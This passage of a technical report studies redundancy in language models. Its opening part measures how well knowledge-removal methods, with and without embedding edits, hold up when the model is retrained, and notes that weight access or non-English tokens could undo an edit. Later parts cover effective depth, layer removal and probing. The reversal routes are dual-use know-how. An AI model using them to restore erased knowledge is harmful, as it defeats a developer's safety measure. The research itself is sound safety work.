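| None (original model) | 84.4% | – | 92.4% | 79.3% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% | 44.9% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% | 56.4% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% | 56.1% |

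RMU gives the clearest comparison. With or without EMBER, erasure seems to remove all the model's knowledge of the concept. But after retraining, the model scores 70% without EMBER and 47% with it, a relative fall of 33%, the largest for any existing method. EMBER roughly halves the accuracy recovered above the 25% expected from guessing. On Gemma, adding EMBER to the two existing methods lowers accuracy after retraining by 16% to 24%. SNMF with EMBER reaches only 35% on Llama, half the best figure for an existing method.

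The embeddings probably don't hold a full second copy of the knowledge, because editing either the embeddings or the MLPs greatly reduced accuracy. EMBER alone reduced accuracy on Llama from 84.4% to 45.8%, and RMU alone reduced it to chance. The intact model therefore seems to need both. The embeddings may instead hold associations that retraining can use to restore access to a fact, so leaving them intact makes relearning easier.

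EMBER may also do more than remove information. Setting δ to 1 subtracts the concept's part of the embedding once, but larger values often worked better, and on Llama the effect leveled off only at about 50 to 100. Subtracting the concept's part 50 times over pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction, so retraining may be less effective partly because the model can no longer identify the token. The direction of the change does matter, though, since random changes scaled to match EMBER's left accuracy at 76.9%.

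The original Gemma model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer. EMBER edits only the input embeddings, because even small changes to the output layer badly damaged the model's text, so an unedited copy of the matrix remains in the output layer. Someone with access to the weights could copy it over the edited embeddings and undo the edit. The edits also cover only English tokens, so the same concept may still be accessible in other languages.

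### The cost of removing more

EMBER's edit takes about a second per concept, and tuning it takes about 10 minutes. The edit changes at most 174 of Llama's tokens, and scores for fluency and following instructions barely fall. But after SNMF and EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie, though it could still describe the scent of a rose. The damage was worst for tokens closely tied to the erased concept.

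The damage to similar topics is much greater. After RMU removed a concept from Llama, accuracy on open-ended questions about similar topics fell from 79.3% to 44.9%. With EMBER added, it fell to 56.4%. Adding EMBER therefore made removal more thorough and less harmful here, probably because the combination allowed gentler edits to the MLPs. By one measure, however, removal was slightly less thorough with EMBER, because RMU and CRISP left the models slightly better able to answer open-ended questions about the erased concept. For RMU on Llama, accuracy on these questions was 8.1% with EMBER and 4.2% without it, compared with 67.1% in the original model.

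*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) avoids the search for copies by controlling where the model stores unwanted knowledge during training. Examples of the unwanted material update only a reserved set of weights. On other examples, the model runs with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. After training, the developers delete the reserved weights. They must decide what to remove before training, and any unwanted material they fail to label can still leave copies in the other weights.

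## Does redundancy grow with model size?

Larger language models usually have more layers and wider residual streams, so they have room for more copies, but it is hard to say whether they hold more. Most studies of size measure how similar the vectors in neighboring layers are, or how much performance a model loses without one of its layers. Neither measure shows how many places hold a given feature, which anyone who wants to locate or remove that feature needs to know.

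These three quantities can differ widely. Suppose the stream at "is" has a length of 100, and one layer adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream, that promotes "German". The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after that layer is 0.99995, so the layer looks redundant. But if nothing else supplies "German", removing the layer changes the model's answer. As we saw with the logit lens, the answer can also be readable at many layers even though only one wrote it.

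### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarize the similarity of a model's layers in one number. They compare the vectors that two layers produce for many texts using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. It gives 1 if one layer's vectors are just a rotated and rescaled version of the other's. If ϱ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

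D = L / (1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/L)·ϱ(k)), with the sum running over k from 1 to L−1

This equals 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. D equals L if the layers are completely unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an effective depth of only 1.47, but this doesn't mean that it wastes almost all of its layers, because states at different layers can be similar even when every layer adds something new. Suppose each layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the others. The state after layer l is the sum of the first l updates, so it has l updates in common with the state after a later layer m. The CKA of the two states is l²/(l·m), or l/m. The states after layers 10 and 20 therefore have a similarity of 0.5.

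We can now add up the similarities. For a given layer m, the values of l/m over all lower layers add up to (m−1)/2. Over all m, this gives L(L−1)/4. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the L self-pairings gives L(L+1)/2, and dividing by the L² pairings gives an average similarity of (L+1)/(2L). The effective depth is therefore

D = 2L/(L+1)

This is 1.5 with three layers and 1.94 with 32. It stays below 2 however many layers there are, even though every layer in this example contributes something new.

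Effective depth is 1.23 in Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and 1.34 in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64. Dividing by the number of layers gives 0.205 and 0.021, which makes redundancy appear to rise tenfold with model size. Nearly all of that apparent rise comes from the larger number of layers, since effective depth hardly changes.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of text, averaging each layer's vectors over a passage. Fifteen models fell 21% to 44% below the reference value. The table shows eight of the 16. The last column gives the measurement with every token's vector scaled to the same length, so that a few very long vectors can't dominate the average.

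| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference value | Gap | Gap with equal token lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1.23 | 1.71 | 28% | 30% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 40% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% | 41% |
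| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% | 34% |

In the main measurement, the gap depends more on the model family than on size. Part of the difference between families comes from the first token, whose vector in Llama-3.1-8B is up to 310 times as long as a typical vector at other positions. When all token vectors are given equal length, the families look much more alike, and a size trend appears in Pythia, where the gap rises at every step from 30% at 70 million parameters to 42% at 1.4 billion. But the gap stays flat in OLMo-2 and Qwen3.5, and it is already 44% in the smallest Qwen model, so size alone can't explain it.

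The gap arises mostly because the updates of different layers are correlated. When Gahtan and colleagues used the measured update sizes in the reference calculation instead of equal ones, the gap remained. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the calculation predicted effective depths even lower than the real ones.

Training has surprisingly little effect on the scale of these numbers. With random weights, Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.1, lower than after training. A random network hasn't learned that Angela Merkel speaks German, so its redundancy can't consist of copies of that fact. Effective depth therefore mainly describes how residual streams accumulate vectors.

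The similarity of neighboring layers needs the same correction for depth. It averages 0.86 in Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and 0.95 in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24. But even if the layers' updates were unrelated and equal in size, it would rise from 0.71 to 0.88. This may be why work with multi-layer SAEs found neighboring layers more alike in larger Pythia models but did not find that each dictionary entry was active at a larger share of layers.

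### Smaller steps in deeper models

If neighboring layers become more alike as models get deeper, each layer must be changing the stream less. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between turn it by roughly 26 degrees. About 99.6% of tokens follow this pattern. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change in the middle layers.

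Across the Pythia family, the average angle by which a middle layer turns the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The first and last layers turn it by a similar amount whatever the model's depth, so they may do the same work in every model while the middle layers divide up the rest.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the effect of depth on prediction error. They fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments with the formula

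loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + e

where m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers and D the amount of training text. The exponent for depth, β, came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to it. The formula fits the data to within 0.4% on average, but it has seven adjustable numbers, and the researchers chose its form rather than deriving it.

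The proposed explanation is that each of ℓ layers makes a noisy estimate of the same transformation, and the residual stream averages these estimates. If their errors are independent, the combined error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss increases with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by this error shrinks as 1/ℓ. Four times as many layers would halve the error and cut that part of the loss to a quarter.

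Another possibility is that the layers take small steps along one smooth path, and a deeper model follows the path more closely. To compare this explanation with averaging, Liu and colleagues trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When each layer of the large network had its own random weights, the loss fell as 1/ℓ. When all its layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the loss fell as 1/ℓ early in training and as 1/ℓ³ after enough training. The 1/ℓ pattern in language models therefore supports averaging, unless those models haven't been trained long enough to show the 1/ℓ³ pattern. The researchers accept that another mechanism could also produce the 1/ℓ pattern.

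Averaging across layers makes a model robust even when no layer holds a complete copy. Suppose nine layers each favor the right answer 70% of the time, independently. A majority vote is right 90% of the time, and still 87% of the time with two of the layers removed. Each layer adds some information that the others lack, so none of them is fully redundant by the definition at the start of this report. Removing any one of them would still have almost no effect.

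In the language models that Liu and colleagues examined, the updates of neighboring layers point in nearly unrelated directions. But Gahtan and colleagues found the updates of neighboring layers strongly similar, with CKA values of 0.60 to 0.85. These results can both be true because CKA ignores rotation. Neighboring layers may encode the same distinctions between texts along different directions, which would make the later update a rewritten copy of the earlier one. The difference could also come from averaging over whole passages, which hides variation between tokens.

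Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) conclude in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that Qwen 2.5 14B stretches the same kind of computation as Qwen 2.5 1.5B over more layers. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of both models. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a linear map can predict most of a vector well while missing a few important directions, so some new computation in the larger model could have gone undetected.

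If the stretching account is right, the number of layers that hold a feature should grow with depth simply because the model has more layers. If "speaks German" is readable in the middle third of the layers in both a 32-layer and an 80-layer model, it spans about 11 layers in the first and 27 in the second. The count more than doubles, but the feature may still have only one source.

### Removing and swapping layers

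In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from small GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also swapped neighboring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so their order can't matter much. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. In an earlier test by Belrose and colleagues, deleting any layer but the first barely raised perplexity.

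Models with more layers tolerated these changes better, but each change also affected a smaller share of their computation. One layer is a twelfth of the smallest GPT-2 and a forty-eighth of the largest. Comparisons between model families have the same problem. GPT-2 XL has about 31 million parameters per layer (1.5 billion over 48 layers), while Pythia-6.9B has over 200 million per layer (32 layers). Lad and colleagues suspect this is one reason GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. They also point to dropout, which OpenAI used in training GPT-2 and which may encourage redundancy. A fairer test of size would remove the same fraction of each model.

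Removing a large fraction of a model's MLP layers harms performance far more than removing a large fraction of its attention layers. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention layers from Llama-3-70B, and its performance fell by only 1.8%. Removing MLP layers caused performance to collapse.

He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream. A layer that writes very little copies little information between positions, so a model can do without it even if no other layer has the same information. This suggests that redundant attention layers aren't a sign that a large model makes many spare copies. They also found redundant attention layers in models with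 random weights, where the redundancy can't be a learned backup.

Studies disagree about which layers are redundant. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that deeper layers change the residual stream less, except for the last layer, which changes it most. On math problems, Csordás and colleagues found a similar drop halfway up the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer in the upper half for the first part of a text, the computations at later tokens hardly changed.

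Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, reached the opposite conclusion. They removed each layer in turn from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both 80-layer models, and measured perplexity on web text. Removing the first layer or so raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, removing a deeper one did more damage, so the lower layers looked more redundant than the upper ones.

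| Study | Models | Measure | Layers that look redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* | Llama 2 7B and 13B | change in the stream | upper, except the last |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | effect on later tokens | upper half, except a few at the top |
| Chen and Wei | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | perplexity after removal | lower, except the first few |

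Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Csordás and colleagues also found that the upper layers matter about as much as the lower ones for the prediction at the current token. They think these layers mainly refine the probabilities of the next word. Perplexity depends on those probabilities at every position, so removing any layer that refines them affects it. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the best option first. This fits a result they cite, in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on such a test but hurt performance on math.

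Self-repair, in which later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one, occurs in models of several sizes. It may also explain part of the pattern in the 70-billion-parameter models, because a lower layer has more layers above it that can compensate. The lower layers would then look redundant even if each is important in the intact model.

If the upper layers write little that later tokens use, most copying between positions should happen in the lower half of the model. An upper layer may still hold many readable features, but they would affect only the prediction at their own position.

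### Architecture and training as rival causes

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences affect redundancy directly. One is where the model normalizes its vectors. If N is the normalization and F is an attention layer or MLP, most current models compute

new x = x + F(N(x))

The residual stream grows as layers add to it, because nothing rescales it. Each layer's function F receives a normalized input, and its output tends not to grow as fast as the stream. If the additions were unrelated and equal in length, the 100th would be a tenth as long as the stream. In that case, more layers mean smaller relative changes, regardless of what the model has learned.

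The original transformer instead computed N(x + F(x)), which rescales the stream after every addition. Very deep models of this kind are hard to train because the training signal fades before it reaches the lower layers. Chen and Wei developed a variant called KEEL that avoids the problem:

new x = N(α·x + F(N(x)))

Here α is the total number of attention layers and MLPs. A KEEL model and a standard one were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, then tested by removing one layer at a time. Removing lower layers did more damage in the KEEL model, so its lower layers were less redundant.

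The KEEL models also scored higher on benchmarks, averaging 55.5 compared with 52.3 for the standard design when both had 512 attention and MLP layers, 3 billion parameters and the same learning rate. Two models of the same size and depth can differ in how well they tolerate the loss of a layer.

KEEL also shows why we shouldn't substitute similarity for removal tests. Early in training, when F's output is about as long as x, multiplying x by 512 means each addition changes the stream by only about 0.2%. The vectors before and after each addition would look almost identical, even though KEEL's trained layers are harder to remove.

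Weakening the residual stream itself is less promising. Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer models that multiplied the stream by a constant before each addition. A constant of 0.75 barely changed effective depth. Constants of 0.5 and 0.25 increased it, but those models learned only how often each character occurs. In this small experiment, the models needed a strong residual stream to learn, but a strong stream also makes layers alike.

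A model given more room for copies doesn't necessarily use it. Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel ones. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied small language models with four streams that start as exact copies of one another. During training, one stream came to supply most of the input to each layer and receive most of the output. They also trained crosscoders across the four streams and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder norm was largest. From layer 4 onward, most features belonged to the dominant stream.

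This assignment can hide copies, because a feature that is nearly as strong in the other three streams still counts only once. The four streams also start with the same token embedding and exchange little information after the first layers, so the token's identity may well remain readable in all of them. But the new features that layers compute go mainly to one stream. When Alimaskina and colleagues made the four streams slightly different at the start, the imbalance shrank and the models predicted text better.

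The training task can change which layers are redundant even when size and architecture stay nearly the same. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which was trained to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Llama's early layers are distinct and its later ones are more alike, while LLaDA's early layers are almost identical over spans of 15 or more layers. Results from two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in training task support the conclusion that the task causes this difference.

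A single dimension of the residual stream accounts for much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers, because its value is extremely large at every token. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the first number their similarity is 0. This dimension makes the layers look redundant, but the model needs it. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it, LLaDA's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 83% to zero.

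Some redundancy remained after they excluded that dimension from the comparison, and it affected pruning. They set half of each model's weights to zero, taking more from either the early layers or the late ones. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more weights than when the late layers did, while Llama did 8.4% worse.

### What a count of copies would need

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) provides the closest evidence on where models of different sizes hold a feature. Bogdan gave short texts such as "A church and organ" to the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. He then used probes at every layer to predict properties of the text, such as whether the two objects are related or whether an analogy is valid.

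In the small model, information about relations between two objects was easiest to read at layers 8 to 12. In the large model, it had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33, with a dip in between. If the large model were a stretched version of the small one, it would have only one peak, at about layers 23 to 34. The two peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, so the large model seems to write this information into the residual stream at two separate depths.

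The two peaks in probe accuracy could mean that a larger model computes the same feature twice, or that its upper layers rewrite what the lower ones computed. We can't distinguish these with a probe. The two models also differ in more than size, because the larger one had been instruction-tuned. We can't use the peaks to count the layers that hold the feature either, because a probe may still work well above chance in the dip between them.

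Bogdan also added the same filler, about 100 words long, after each short text and applied the probes to the vector at the last filler word. The probes predicted properties of the opening sentence better than chance. Because the filler never changed, attention must have carried this information forward. The probes did better in the larger model on every one of these tests, so copies at distant positions may become easier to read as models grow. But Bogdan tested only one filler position, so the results don't show how many others held a copy.

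No study here counts the copies of one feature at every position and layer across a family of models. Such a study could use Pythia, whose models share their training data, and a feature with clear labels, such as the plural marking that spreads through a clause in Pythia-70M. Probing every combination of position and layer would show how many hold the feature. Wider vectors make it easier for a linear probe to separate two classes, so the study would need to equalize the probes' power across model sizes, for instance by reducing every vector to the same number of dimensions. Probing untrained models of the same shape would show how much of the count comes from the architecture and the input alone.

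Researchers should also report the count of readable cells as a share of the grid, since deeper models have more cells. To find the copies that a model can use, they would then have to remove the feature from more and more positions until the model answers incorrectly. If larger models still answer correctly after the feature is removed from more positions, their usable redundancy has grown. If the count of readable cells rises only in proportion to the number of layers, the extra copies may just be the residual stream carrying the same vector through more layers.
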